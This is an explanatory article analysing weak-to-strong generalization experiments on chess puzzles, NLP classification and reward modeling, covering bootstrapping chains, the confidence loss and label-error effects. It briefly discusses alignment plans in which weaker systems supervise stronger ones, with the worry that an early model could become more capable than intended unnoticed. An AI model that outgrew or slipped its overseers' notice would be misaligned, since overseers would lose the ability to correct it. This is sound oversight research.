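These results help separate the effects of wrong labels from those of a lack of hard examples. Models trained on perfect labels for easy puzzles made no progress on hard ones, so wrong labels aren't needed to explain a lack of progress there. But a lack of hard examples doesn't seem to explain why some students fell below their zero-shot scores on the test set as a whole. Wrong labels are the more likely cause, since models trained only on easy puzzles generally rose above their zero-shot scores.

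That inference isn't certain, because the two kinds of training data differ in more than label accuracy. Students trained on weak moves saw puzzles of every difficulty, including hard ones with mostly wrong answers, while the easy-only models saw no hard puzzles. A closer comparison would train a student only on the puzzles its supervisor had solved. Burns and colleagues did something similar on language tasks, keeping the questions that models above a given size consistently got right. Adding harder questions generally improved accuracy, though large models often did well with easy questions alone.

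Nobody could pick out the supervisor's correct labels without already knowing the right answers, so the researchers instead tried training the student only on the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. On both chess and the language tasks, this helped only when the labels were very inaccurate (about 60% correct, for example) and stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

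### What later work found about easy training data

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, ran a similar chess experiment with much smaller models. They used a version of GPT-2 pretrained on chess games, with a vocabulary designed for chess moves, and divided their Lichess training puzzles into seven difficulty levels. They trained one model on each level and another on a random mixture, then tested all eight across the full range. The single-level models tended to improve most over the mixture-trained model on puzzles about as hard as those they had trained on. These gains extended further into other difficulty levels in chess than in the study's two sets of math problems, for which the researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

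This broadly agrees with OpenAI's finding that the benefit extends beyond the training puzzles but has limits. However, Ding and colleagues used a different baseline. They compared each model with one trained on mixed puzzles, so their results don't show whether training on easy puzzles made a model worse on hard puzzles than no training at all.

Results on language tasks have been more encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on science questions, general-knowledge trivia and math problems. They measured success with a formula that resembles PGR but starts from the untrained model. They called it the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

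SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three scores are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to models trained on easy or hard examples, and "unsupervised" is the zero-shot score. The researchers chose this baseline because a strong model without training can greatly outperform a trained weak model, as it did in their experiments. The same problem arises with large models on chess. With the zero-shot score as the baseline, the larger student in the invented example above recovers (32 − 40) / (80 − 40), or −20%, of the gap, compared with a PGR of +20%.

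Hase and colleagues found that easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. On college science and math questions, putting ten eighth-grade science questions in the prompt recovered 74%, and using third-grade questions recovered 57%. On OpenAI's hardest chess puzzles, the equivalent figure would be about zero or slightly negative, if training on hard puzzles helps at all.

The amount of training may account for some of this difference. Hase and colleagues mostly used about ten examples in a prompt or 160 for finetuning, which may be enough to show a model what the task is without teaching it to give easy answers. OpenAI trained its chess models on up to 50,000 easy puzzles, going through them five times. The tasks also differ. A model may already have learned the answer to a college science question, but a hard puzzle requires it to work out several moves ahead, and OpenAI's models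 couldn't write out those moves before answering. When Hase and colleagues finetuned models, transfer to hard questions was weakest on math word problems, where the model also had to work through several steps to produce its own answer.

Bad labels can make hard examples less useful for training than easy ones. Hase and colleagues tested this by adding label errors to high-school and college questions, with twice the error rate on the college questions. Once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, training on the high-school questions gave better results on the college test than training on the college questions.

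## What did bootstrapping through intermediate model sizes recover?

On chess, students recovered far more of the performance gap when their supervisor was only slightly smaller. Burns and colleagues therefore trained models of increasing size in sequence, each on puzzle labels from the one before. This bootstrapping raised PGR compared with training in a single step, most of all for the largest students, and was the best method they found for chess.

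### Where the idea came from

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed bootstrapping years before this study tested it on chess. People may be unable to supervise an AI system far more capable than they are, but they might be able to supervise one that is only slightly more capable. That system could then help them supervise a more capable one, and so on.

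Burns and colleagues credit the idea of bootstrapping to several writers, including Paul Christiano, who had written about it since 2014. In his early version, an overseer keeps up with a slightly smarter agent by thinking for much longer. *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a 2016 essay he republished on the forum LessWrong, describes a fuller cycle. Someone makes a weak AI system temporarily stronger, for instance by having many copies work on parts of a problem, uses the stronger combination to train a better system, and then starts again with that one. In his example, a system can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but a person can still find out by asking it how much of each dissolves in a liter and comparing the amounts.

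The chess experiment leaves out this strengthening step. Each model picks a move immediately, and the next model must improve on those moves through weak-to-strong generalization alone. A closer test of Christiano's proposal might let each model examine several moves and the likely replies before choosing a label.

Many plans for controlling very capable AI include some form of bootstrapping. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues adopt a plan in which OpenAI would first align a model that can do alignment research, then have it work out how to align much more capable models. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies similar steps in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic but questions whether companies will carry them out. In *Bootstrapped alignment*, Worley (2021) reluctantly calls the approach the only realistic option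 if developers are racing. He worries that an early system in the chain could be far more capable than intended without anyone noticing.

### The procedure on chess

The chain consists of four models of increasing size, here called M1 to M4:

1. M1 trains on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, then chooses moves for 50,000 new puzzles.
2. M2 trains on M1's moves, then chooses moves for another 50,000 new puzzles.
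3. M3 trains on M2's moves, then chooses moves for another 50,000.
4. M4 trains on M3's moves and takes the test.

M1 is the weak supervisor and M4 is the strong student. The intermediate models, M2 and M3, each learn from the previous model and then supervise the next. Only M1 trains on correct answers. Each model starts from its own pretrained base, so one model passes only a list of moves to the next.

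For example, if M1 used a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, intermediate models using 1/10,000 and 1/100 of GPT-4's compute would split the millionfold jump into three 100-fold steps.

Using new puzzles at each step matters because M2 might repeat M1's moves on the puzzles it trained on. M3 would then learn much the same thing as it would from M1 directly.

### How much the chain recovered

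With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening as it had under naive finetuning. The plots include both intermediate and final models, so a steady rise along a chain means that each student solved more puzzles than its teacher.

Bootstrapping doesn't help M2, because M2 trains directly on M1's moves, as in naive finetuning. Any benefit begins with M3. The largest students also had the most room to improve, because they had the lowest PGRs under naive finetuning.

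Burns and colleagues call the improvement substantial but print no accuracies or PGRs for the bootstrapped students, so it is hard to say how much of the gap remained. The closest figure is in their discussion of reward modeling, where they describe PGRs of roughly 30–40% as competitive with the results on language tasks and chess. This is only a rough guide, because they don't say whether those chess results include bootstrapping.

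Burns and colleagues don't present bootstrapping as a solution. In OpenAI's announcement, they say only that it showed "signs of life". In the 2023 paper, they call it a "plausible" avenue and warn that naive bootstrapping alone won't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. In the conference version, they call it "promising" and leave out the warning, although they describe the same results.

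Some students had done worse than the same models without finetuning, and it is also unclear whether bootstrapping fixed this. Burns and colleagues plot the bootstrapped students against that zero-shot baseline too, but don't say whether any fell below it.

### Why several short steps can beat a long one

A simple calculation shows how the gains could add up. Let s be a student's accuracy, c the ceiling for a model of its size, and p the PGR of a single step. The accuracy of the student at step i is then:

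s_i = s_(i−1) + p(c_i − s_(i−1))

Here s_(i−1) is the accuracy of the student's supervisor. As an invented example, suppose M1 solves 20% of the puzzles, the ceilings for M2, M3 and M4 are 40%, 60% and 80%, and every step has a PGR of 0.4.

- M2 solves 20 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 28%.
- M3 solves 28 + 0.4 × (60 − 28) = 40.8%.
- M4 solves 40.8 + 0.4 × (80 − 40.8) = 56.5%.

If M4 trained directly on M1's moves with a PGR of 0.1, it would solve 20 + 0.1 × (80 − 20) = 26% of the puzzles. The chain reaches 56.5%, more than double that. Its overall PGR, measured from M1's accuracy to M4's ceiling, is 36.5/60, or about 0.61, which is higher than the PGR of any single step.

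The difference can determine whether training is worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, the large student also had a supervisor at 20% and a ceiling of 80%, and it could solve 40% of the puzzles without finetuning. The chain would raise that student's score above 40%, whereas the direct step would lower it.

Most of the gain in this example comes from the higher PGR of the short steps. If each of the three steps had a PGR of 0.1, the same as the direct step, M4 would reach 31%, because each student would learn from a slightly better supervisor than the one before. Raising each step's PGR to 0.4 adds the other 25 points. A PGR of about 0.05 per step would be enough for the chain to match the direct step's 26%.

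Under the formula, adding more steps also improves the final student. With six steps, ceilings rising from 30% to 80% in steps of 10, and the same PGR of 0.4, the final student would solve about 66%. In practice there must be a limit, since each step can pass on mistakes. Burns and colleagues describe only chains of three steps, so their results don't show where the limit is.

### Does a weakly trained model teach as well?

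The calculation assumes that a bootstrapped model supervises as well as a model of the same size trained on correct answers. The high PGRs for small gaps came from supervisors trained on correct answers, but in a chain only M1 is trained that way. M2 is trained on M1's moves, including the wrong ones, and M3 on M2's.

In the example, M2 solves 28% of the puzzles, whereas a model of the same size trained on correct answers would solve 40%. The formula accounts for this lower accuracy by starting M3 from 28%, but not for the possibility that worse labels also reduce the share of the gap M3 recovers. The near-zero PGRs under the smallest supervisors suggest that they might.

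In the next table, the PGR stays at 0.4 for the first step, because M1 was trained on correct answers, and is lower for the other two steps.

| PGR at each step | M2 | M3 | M4 | Overall PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 28% | 40.8% | 56.5% | 0.61 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 28% | 34.4% | 43.5% | 0.39 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 28% | 31.2% | 36.1% | 0.27 |
| 0.4, 0, 0 | 28% | 28% | 28% | 0.13 |
| One direct step at 0.1 | – | – | 26% | 0.10 |

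A chain can therefore beat a direct step even if weakly trained models are much worse supervisors. In the fourth row, M3 and M4 do no better than their supervisors, but M4 still slightly outperforms the direct student because M2 improved on M1. This result depends on the invented numbers. If the direct step had a PGR of 0.15, the direct student would reach 29% and beat this chain.

Bootstrapping helped on chess, so the assumption can't have failed completely there. The study's training runs could show how well it held. M3 in the chain learned from an M2 trained on weak labels, while some students in the naive experiments learned from supervisors trained on correct answers. Where the model sizes match, comparing the PGRs of these two kinds of student would show how much teaching ability M2 lost by learning from weak labels. Burns and colleagues don't report this comparison.

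The assumption seems less likely to hold outside chess. In early experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. PGR in reward modeling was low but didn't fall much as the gap widened, so the formula predicts a small benefit from repetition alone. But that benefit is probably no more than about one percentage point of accuracy, so the researchers could easily have missed it.

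Later tests of chains disagree. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that chains with filtered labels beat direct transfer on chess, and *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that adding one intermediate model improved generalization. But Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found that chains did worse than direct transfer on math problems, even though the intermediate teachers were more accurate than the smallest one. Their method differs from OpenAI's because the teacher scores the student's own text instead of supplying answers to copy. Still, in their experiments, a teacher's accuracy was a poor guide to how much its student would learn.

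### Did the extra puzzles or compute explain the gain?

A three-step chain uses 200,000 training puzzles, while the direct step it is compared with uses 100,000, half for the supervisor and half for the student. The chain also takes four finetuning runs instead of two and requires pretrained models at the intermediate sizes.

Burns and colleagues don't report a control for the additional puzzles or compute. This is a weakness, but the extra puzzles probably don't account for much of the gain. M4 trains on 50,000 puzzles with or without the chain. The additional 100,000 puzzles come without correct answers, and they affect M4 only through the moves that M2 and M3 choose for them. M1 also labels 50,000 puzzles in both cases, so the chain needs no more labels from the original supervisor. This would be important if the supervisor were a person, whose time would be expensive.

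One possible control is to train M4 directly on 150,000 of M1's moves, as many weak labels as the entire chain uses. The extra labels might not help M4. Burns and colleagues argue that with unlimited weak labels, naive finetuning should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. More labels could help at first by making the task clearer to the student, but later harm it as it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

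Another control would keep the number of steps and puzzles but remove the intermediate sizes. A copy of the largest model would train on M1's moves and label new puzzles for a second, fresh copy, which would train on those labels and label more puzzles for a third. If the third copy did as well as M4 does in the ordinary chain, the benefit would come from repeated relabeling, and the short steps in size would be unnecessary. This control seems more useful than the other because it directly tests the reason for using intermediate models.

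The additional compute is less of a concern. Smaller models take less compute to finetune, so when the model sizes are far apart, finetuning M2 and M3 should add little to the compute needed for M4. M4 gets the same number of training updates with or without bootstrapping.

### Can errors pass down the chain?

Only M1 is trained on the correct answers. If M1 tends to take an undefended pawn when a quiet move would win, M2 may learn the same mistake and pass it on to M3. M2 is more accurate overall, so its remaining mistakes may be more consistent than M1's, which could make them easier for M3 to learn.

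In the conference version, Burns and colleagues suggest that future work should check whether bootstrapping leads to "model collapse", in which models deteriorate as they train on the output of earlier models. This risk should be limited in the chess experiment because the chain is short and every student begins with its own knowledge of chess from pretraining, which gives it a chance to reject some of its supervisor's mistakes. Accuracy also rose steadily, so inherited errors didn't outweigh the gains over three steps.

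However, overall accuracy can rise while one type of error persists. M4 might solve many more easy puzzles than M1 and still repeat M1's mistakes on hard ones. As with the naive students, Burns and colleagues give no breakdown by puzzle rating, and they don't report how often M4 repeats M1's wrong moves. For people supervising a superhuman system, these checks would become harder with each step, since later models would work on problems whose answers nobody knew.

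## How do the chess results compare with the NLP classification tasks?

For a given supervisor, as students got larger, they recovered more of the performance gap on the natural language processing (NLP) tasks but less of it on chess. Burns and colleagues used the same family of models for both, so the difference must come from the tasks or from how the researchers set them up. Several parts of the setup differed, so the cause is hard to isolate.

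| | NLP tasks | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| PGR with very weak supervisors | Above 20%, even for far larger students | Close to zero |
| Higher PGRs | Often above 50%, for the largest students | Sometimes above 40%, for small gaps |
| Effect of a larger supervisor | PGR rises | PGR rises |
| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls |
| Bootstrapping | Small gains in early tests | Substantial gains |
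| Best method in the study | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping |

The PGRs in the table are for naive finetuning, and those for NLP are medians over 22 datasets.

On a language task where both PGR and the ceiling rise with student size, the student's accuracy must rise too, so a developer with a fixed supervisor would benefit from a better pretrained model. In chess, PGR fell as students got larger, so that benefit isn't guaranteed.

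The NLP recovery figures for the largest students are less clear. Burns and colleagues say in their introduction that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it, but in their results they give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The two figures may refer to supervisors of different sizes.

Finetuning also had more room to improve accuracy on the NLP tasks than on chess. The researchers tested models without finetuning on seven of the language datasets, prompting them to respond with 1 if an answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Accuracy was poor at most model sizes and improved sharply only for the largest. On chess, the researchers call the zero-shot baseline strong, so finetuning on weak labels had to improve on what the base model could already do.

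On the NLP tasks, prompting the largest models with five weakly labeled examples worked about as well as naive finetuning on weak labels, and sometimes better.

### Bootstrapping outside chess

Bootstrapping works well when short steps have a much higher PGR than long ones. That was true on chess but not on NLP, where PGR rose or stayed about the same as the gap between supervisor and student widened. In the conference version, Burns and colleagues conjecture that this is why bootstrapping helped so little on NLP.

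An invented example shows how a chain of short steps can do worse than one long step. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% on a two-choice task and the largest student has a ceiling of 90%. If training that student directly gives a PGR of 0.5, it reaches 75%. Now add two intermediate models with ceilings of 70% and 80%, let each student supervise the next, and suppose each step has a PGR of 0.25. The three students score 62.5%, 66.9% and 72.7%, so the chain ends slightly below the direct step, even though it requires training three students instead of one.

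*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested bootstrapping on a different problem, in which GPT-4o mini had to learn a style or concept from a weak model's answers without becoming less accurate. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo as an intermediate model reduced the loss of accuracy, but the researchers still considered the final model's loss too large.

### The confidence loss

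Naive finetuning penalizes a student for disagreeing with its supervisor, even when the student is right. The confidence loss partly offsets this by also rewarding the student for being sure of its own answer. For each question x, training minimizes:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

- f(x) is the probability that the student gives to answer 1 (as opposed to 0).
- f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability for the same answer, which is the soft label.
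- f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction turned into a definite answer. It is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target.
- α is the weight on the student's own answer.

Minimizing this loss is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂_t(x). Suppose that the supervisor gives answer 1 a probability of 0.4, the student gives it 0.8, and t is 0.5. Under naive finetuning the target is 0.4, so training lowers the student's probability toward the supervisor's. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student becomes slightly more confident in answer 1.

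Over the first fifth of training, the researchers gradually raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Starting at zero presumably gives the student time to learn what the task is from the supervisor before its own answers affect training.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss increased the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. The method did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students. It also sometimes lowered performance when the gap was small or when larger models did worse on a dataset even with correct labels.

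On the NLP tasks, the confidence loss helped most when the strong model was much larger than its weak supervisor. Naive finetuning on chess did worst in that case, but Burns and colleagues report no chess results for the confidence loss.

### Why the confidence loss doesn't carry over directly to chess

If a student that trains on its own answers starts out favoring answer 1, the extra term rewards it for favoring 1 more strongly, and it could end up giving that answer to every question. The researchers prevented this by resetting the threshold t for every batch so that exactly half of the questions were above it. In a batch of 32, the 16 questions with the highest probabilities count as 1 and the other 16 as 0.

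This balancing step depends on knowing that about half of the correct answers are 1, a proportion the researchers set when they prepared the datasets. For datasets with a less even split, they suggest estimating the proportions from the supervisor's predictions.

Balancing the chess labels would require knowing how often each move should be the answer. Chess notation can express thousands of moves, most of which don't appear in a given batch of 32 puzzles, and the legal moves change with each position. There is no reason to expect "Qf5" to be correct in any particular share of puzzles. Burns and colleagues accordingly describe balancing as practical only for classification tasks with few classes.

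The rest of the method could still be used for chess. Balancing helped a lot in a few cases but made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, so a chess version could drop it and use the student's most probable move as f̂. Where the student and supervisor disagree, an α of 0.75 would put three quarters of the target on the student's move and a quarter on the supervisor's. This might at least stop a large student from falling far below its zero-shot accuracy, since it would mostly keep its own moves.

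There are reasons for doubt, though. The researchers tried simpler losses that only push the student's probabilities away from 0.5, and got negative results when they left out rebalancing or when one class was much more common than the other. The chess labels are also hard labels, so the blended target would give the supervisor's move the same weight whether the supervisor had high or low confidence in it.

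Burns and colleagues suggest a different loss that might suit tasks like chess. It multiplies the supervisor's probability for each answer by the student's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It needs no balancing across a batch, and in early experiments it beat naive finetuning on two NLP tasks, though it did much worse than the main confidence loss. But it would have no effect with the study's chess labels, which give one move a probability of 1 and every other move 0. After multiplying and rescaling, the target is still the supervisor's move. For the loss to have an effect, the supervisor would have to give more than one move a nonzero probability.

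Another option is to add the strong student's own answers to the training data. *A transfer learning framework* did this because it couldn't change the loss function for OpenAI's models. It included each training question twice, once with the weak teacher's answer and once with the strong student's. Accuracy improved, but the student learned less of the intended style. Chess has no style to teach, so this drawback might matter less there.

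### Keeping only the confident labels

On chess as on NLP, training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% correct.

Burns and colleagues found that the supervisors' labels were typically well calibrated, so when a supervisor gave an answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. Filtering by confidence therefore should have produced more accurate labels. But it also removed 80% to 95% of the examples, and the remaining ones were probably easier than average. The easy-puzzle experiments had already shown that training on easy puzzles, even with perfect labels, did not improve accuracy on hard ones.

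The 60% figure is also hard to apply to chess. A supervisor that can answer a fifth of two-choice questions and guesses on the rest will get 60% right on average, but a chess supervisor with 60% accuracy has found the right move in most of the puzzles. The researchers give no separate cutoff for chess, so it is unclear how inaccurate chess labels have to be before filtering helps.

### What else differed between the settings

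The NLP models chose between two answers and the chess models wrote a move, but many other things differed as well, so the contrast may not be due to classification versus generation. The table includes reward modeling, in which the model predicts which of two replies a human rater preferred.

| | NLP tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | One of two | A move, written as text | One of two |
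| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | Very low, with often a few dozen legal moves | 50% |
| Weak labels | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using weak labels | No | No |
| Output layer | New, with two outputs | Same as in pretraining | New, with one output |
| Data behind the main result | Median of 22 datasets | One dataset | One mixture of datasets |

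Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the two-choice NLP tasks, but this floor doesn't change PGR by itself. If a model can solve some questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is halfway between the share it can solve and 100%. This halves both the student's gain and the total gap, so PGR, the ratio of the two, stays the same. The floor does make PGR noisier, because the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in accuracy. A useful NLP supervisor also labels more than half of the examples correctly, whereas a chess supervisor can be useful even if most of its moves are wrong.

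The chess students were trained on hard labels, which carried no information about the supervisor's confidence. This could well have lowered PGR on chess, but Burns and colleagues don't report training chess students on soft labels, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The chess students trained for five passes over the data, compared with two in the NLP experiments, which gave them more opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes. In the NLP experiments, stopping at the best point according to the correct answers raised median PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but a real developer wouldn't have those answers. Stopping according to the weak labels raised it by only about 5 points. If the effect on chess were similar, early stopping would have helped a little but wouldn't have closed the gap between the chess and NLP results. The effect might be larger in chess because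 the students trained for longer.

The chess models kept their original output layer, which chooses the next word or characters, and had to write every character of the move correctly. For the NLP tasks, the researchers replaced this layer with a new one that has only two outputs. They gave it the old layer's weights for the symbols "0" and "1", so the model started out almost as if it were going to write one of those two characters. In a side experiment on the NLP tasks, they trained only the new output layer and left the rest of the model frozen. Accuracy was lower but the trends were much the same, so the NLP pattern doesn't seem to depend on retraining the whole model.

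Chess is a single dataset, while the NLP median summarizes 22. The researchers also plot each NLP dataset separately, and the curves vary a lot. On some datasets, accuracy falls as models get larger, even when the labels are correct. Chess may look unusual next to the median but be no more unusual than the most unusual NLP datasets. The plots identify the datasets only by number, for confidentiality, so readers can't check whether the ones that behave like chess have anything in common.

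A fairer comparison, which the study does not include, would turn the chess puzzles into two-choice questions. The researchers did this with multiple-choice questions by pairing each question with one of its possible answers and asking whether that answer is correct. For chess, the model would get a puzzle and a candidate move and say whether the move is the best one, which it would be in half of the examples. Using soft labels and the NLP training recipe, this experiment would show whether PGR still falls as student models get larger. If it did, the cause would have to be something about chess. If PGR rose instead, the cause would be the format or the training recipe, and further runs could separate the two.

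### Reward modeling as a third case

Reward modeling is closer to NLP than to chess in most of the ways listed above. The model chooses between two options, learns from soft labels and has a new output layer. Yet naive students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. Bootstrapping didn't improve these results.

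So a two-choice format isn't enough to produce the good NLP results. The format also doesn't rank the three settings consistently. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, chess students did better than reward models, with PGRs that could exceed 40%. With the smallest supervisors, chess PGRs were close to zero, no better than those for reward modeling and probably worse.

The lack of early stopping doesn't explain much either. When Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best point to stop reward model training, PGR typically rose by only about 5 points.

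The researchers suspect that the task is part of the problem. A base model has been trained on many conversations, but it may not have already learned which of two replies a rater would prefer. To test this, they first trained the students to predict the text of the dataset's conversations, with both good and bad replies included but no ratings shown. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling models got the same extra training and improved too. Adding ideal early stopping brought PGR to about 30 to 40%.

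This explanation fits chess less well, because the base models had already learned chess in pretraining and so were familiar with finding good moves. The low chess PGRs at wide gaps between supervisor and student seem to have another cause. Burns and colleagues leave open even the question of why NLP and reward modeling results differ.

Reward modeling PGRs are also sensitive to small errors in accuracy. The plotted accuracies all lie between 60% and 72%, so the gap between the weakest supervisor and the best ceiling is at most 12 points. A one-point error in a student's accuracy therefore changes its PGR by at least 0.08.

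In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained open reward models with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion. On the dataset they were trained on, students often matched or approached the ceiling, both with naive finetuning and with the confidence loss. In one case the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5%, which is possible only when the supervisor and the ceiling model have almost the same score. The gains often failed to carry over to other preference datasets. One naively finetuned student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on its own dataset of harmless and harmful replies but by only 0.52 on another.

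These results look better than OpenAI's, but the gap in size was much smaller and the data were different. Most of the models had also been trained as assistants, so comparing replies may have been more familiar to them. That would fit the explanation Burns and colleagues proposed, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

### How the NLP results have held up

The basic NLP result has held up well. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on OpenAI's language datasets and a few others. Four of the 25 datasets were uninformative because every model got a nearly perfect score. On the other 21, PGR was always above zero. The group measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, so its PGRs aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

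The evidence for the confidence loss is weaker. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement wasn't significant in statistical tests that also accounted for the size of each difference (p = 0.135 and 0.079), so the differences must have been fairly large on the few where it did worse. This is consistent with OpenAI's results. EleutherAI estimated that its student had only 256 times its supervisor's compute on OpenAI's scale, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of model size. OpenAI's plots show little benefit from the confidence loss at those sizes.

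*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) found that the confidence loss helped modestly on a text classification task. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model supervised Qwen-7B, whose ceiling was 89.8%. The confidence loss raised the student's accuracy from 77.5% with naive finetuning to 79.3%, and its PGR from 0.42 to 0.51. Combining the labels of three weak models helped more, raising PGR to about 0.6 without the confidence loss and 0.76 with it.

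EleutherAI also tried a method similar to bootstrapping, but without the intermediate model sizes. A trained student relabeled its own training questions, and a fresh copy of the same large model then trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement, so repeated relabeling doesn't seem to help on its own, at least on NLP tasks.

EleutherAI used only one pair of models, so its results can't show whether larger students do better. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. It used the smallest GPT-2 as the supervisor and the three larger versions as students on four language datasets. On all four, larger students had lower test loss and disagreed more with the supervisor. However, the researchers trained only the output layers and measured loss, not PGR, and the largest GPT-2 is tiny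 by current standards.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the NLP setup with larger, newer open models, using the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where their answers were less similar to their supervisors' answers, and this similarity depended mostly on the task. Gains can therefore differ greatly between tasks even when the format, training recipe and models stay the same.

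## Why did larger students recover less of the gap on chess?

Nobody has established why larger students recovered less of the gap on chess. Burns and colleagues report the pattern without explaining it. They measured how often students gave the same answers as their supervisors, and they ran side experiments, none on chess, on how different kinds of label error affect a student. Later researchers have added theory and some chess experiments. None of this later work repeats OpenAI's chess runs, so applying it to them takes some inference.

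Larger base models solved more chess puzzles before any finetuning, so the larger students had more ability to draw on. The question is why they showed so little of it after training on a weak supervisor's moves.

### Did students copy the supervisor's mistakes?

Supervisor-student agreement is the share of test items on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. Burns and colleagues found that under naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three settings and at all model sizes.

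Such high agreement means that the two models share some mistakes. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its student agrees with it on 48%. They can agree on the right move in at most 20% of the puzzles, so they must choose the same wrong move in at least 28%. Two models that are both wrong always agree on a two-choice task, but they would seldom pick the same wrong chess move by accident because they have dozens of moves to choose from.

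The student and supervisor could still choose the same wrong move, such as a capture that looks good but isn't, even if the student had never trained on the supervisor's moves. Measuring how much agreement the training caused would require knowing how often the same large model agreed with the supervisor before finetuning, which Burns and colleagues don't report.

On chess, larger students agreed less with their weak supervisors. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for the falling PGR, that larger students are better at copying their supervisors, because better copying should have raised agreement.

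Burns and colleagues found that larger students also agreed less with their supervisors on the language tasks, especially on questions the supervisor had got wrong. This surprised them because larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they train on. They suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble learning the errors of a smaller one, at least from limited data. They report only overall agreement for chess, so the decline there could come from puzzles the supervisor solved, puzzles it failed, or both.

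A student can disagree more with its supervisor without being right more often. In an invented example, a supervisor solves 20 of 100 puzzles and labels training data for two students.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 18 | 18 |
| Only the supervisor right | 2 | 2 |
| Only the student right | 14 | 14 |
| Both wrong, same move | 30 | 15 |
| Both wrong, different moves | 36 | 51 |
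| **Student's accuracy** | 32% | 32% |
| **Agreement** | 48% | 33% |

The larger student copies half as many of the weak supervisor's mistakes as the smaller student does, but it makes other wrong moves instead. If its ceiling is higher than the smaller student's, its performance gap recovered (PGR) is lower.

In chess, a student that stops copying a wrong move can still choose another wrong one, whereas on a two-choice task it automatically gives the right answer. This may partly explain why, as agreement between student and supervisor fell, PGR rose on the language tasks but fell on chess. It doesn't explain why a larger student, which knows more chess, would so often swap one wrong move for another.

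### Random and predictable mistakes

A student may learn some kinds of mistake more easily than others. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial labels on language data.

One experiment used a medium-sized model's internal representations of science questions, each a long list of numbers. The supervisors were simple classifiers trained on only the first part of each list. The student classifier saw the whole list, so it could reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly, and it barely improved on its supervisors.

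The researchers then made labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. Finally, the researchers added random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the predictable ones.

Wrong labels are harder for a student to overcome when they are concentrated in one type of question than when they are random. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels on any type of question are still right, so a student that learns the most common answer for each type will be right nearly every time. But if the wrong 30% are all questions of one type, the most common answer for that type is wrong, and more data only increases the student's confidence in it.

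Burns and colleagues also compared several kinds of label error on the same datasets, keeping the error rate equal to the real supervisor's. For example, one set of labels was wrong on the longest questions, and another was wrong at random. PGR varied widely with the kind of error. Students learned the long-question errors much faster than a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

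In the most extreme test, OpenAI's researchers added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's answer, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, average PGR fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

A small chess model probably makes both kinds of mistake. It may routinely take the most valuable piece it can, or give check whenever possible, and a student that can already play chess could easily learn to imitate this. It may also misidentify where a piece is after a long list of moves and choose a move that makes no sense on the board, which would be much harder to predict. OpenAI's supervisors always gave their most probable move, so their mistakes were repeatable, but a repeatable mistake can still be effectively random for a student that can't identify its cause.

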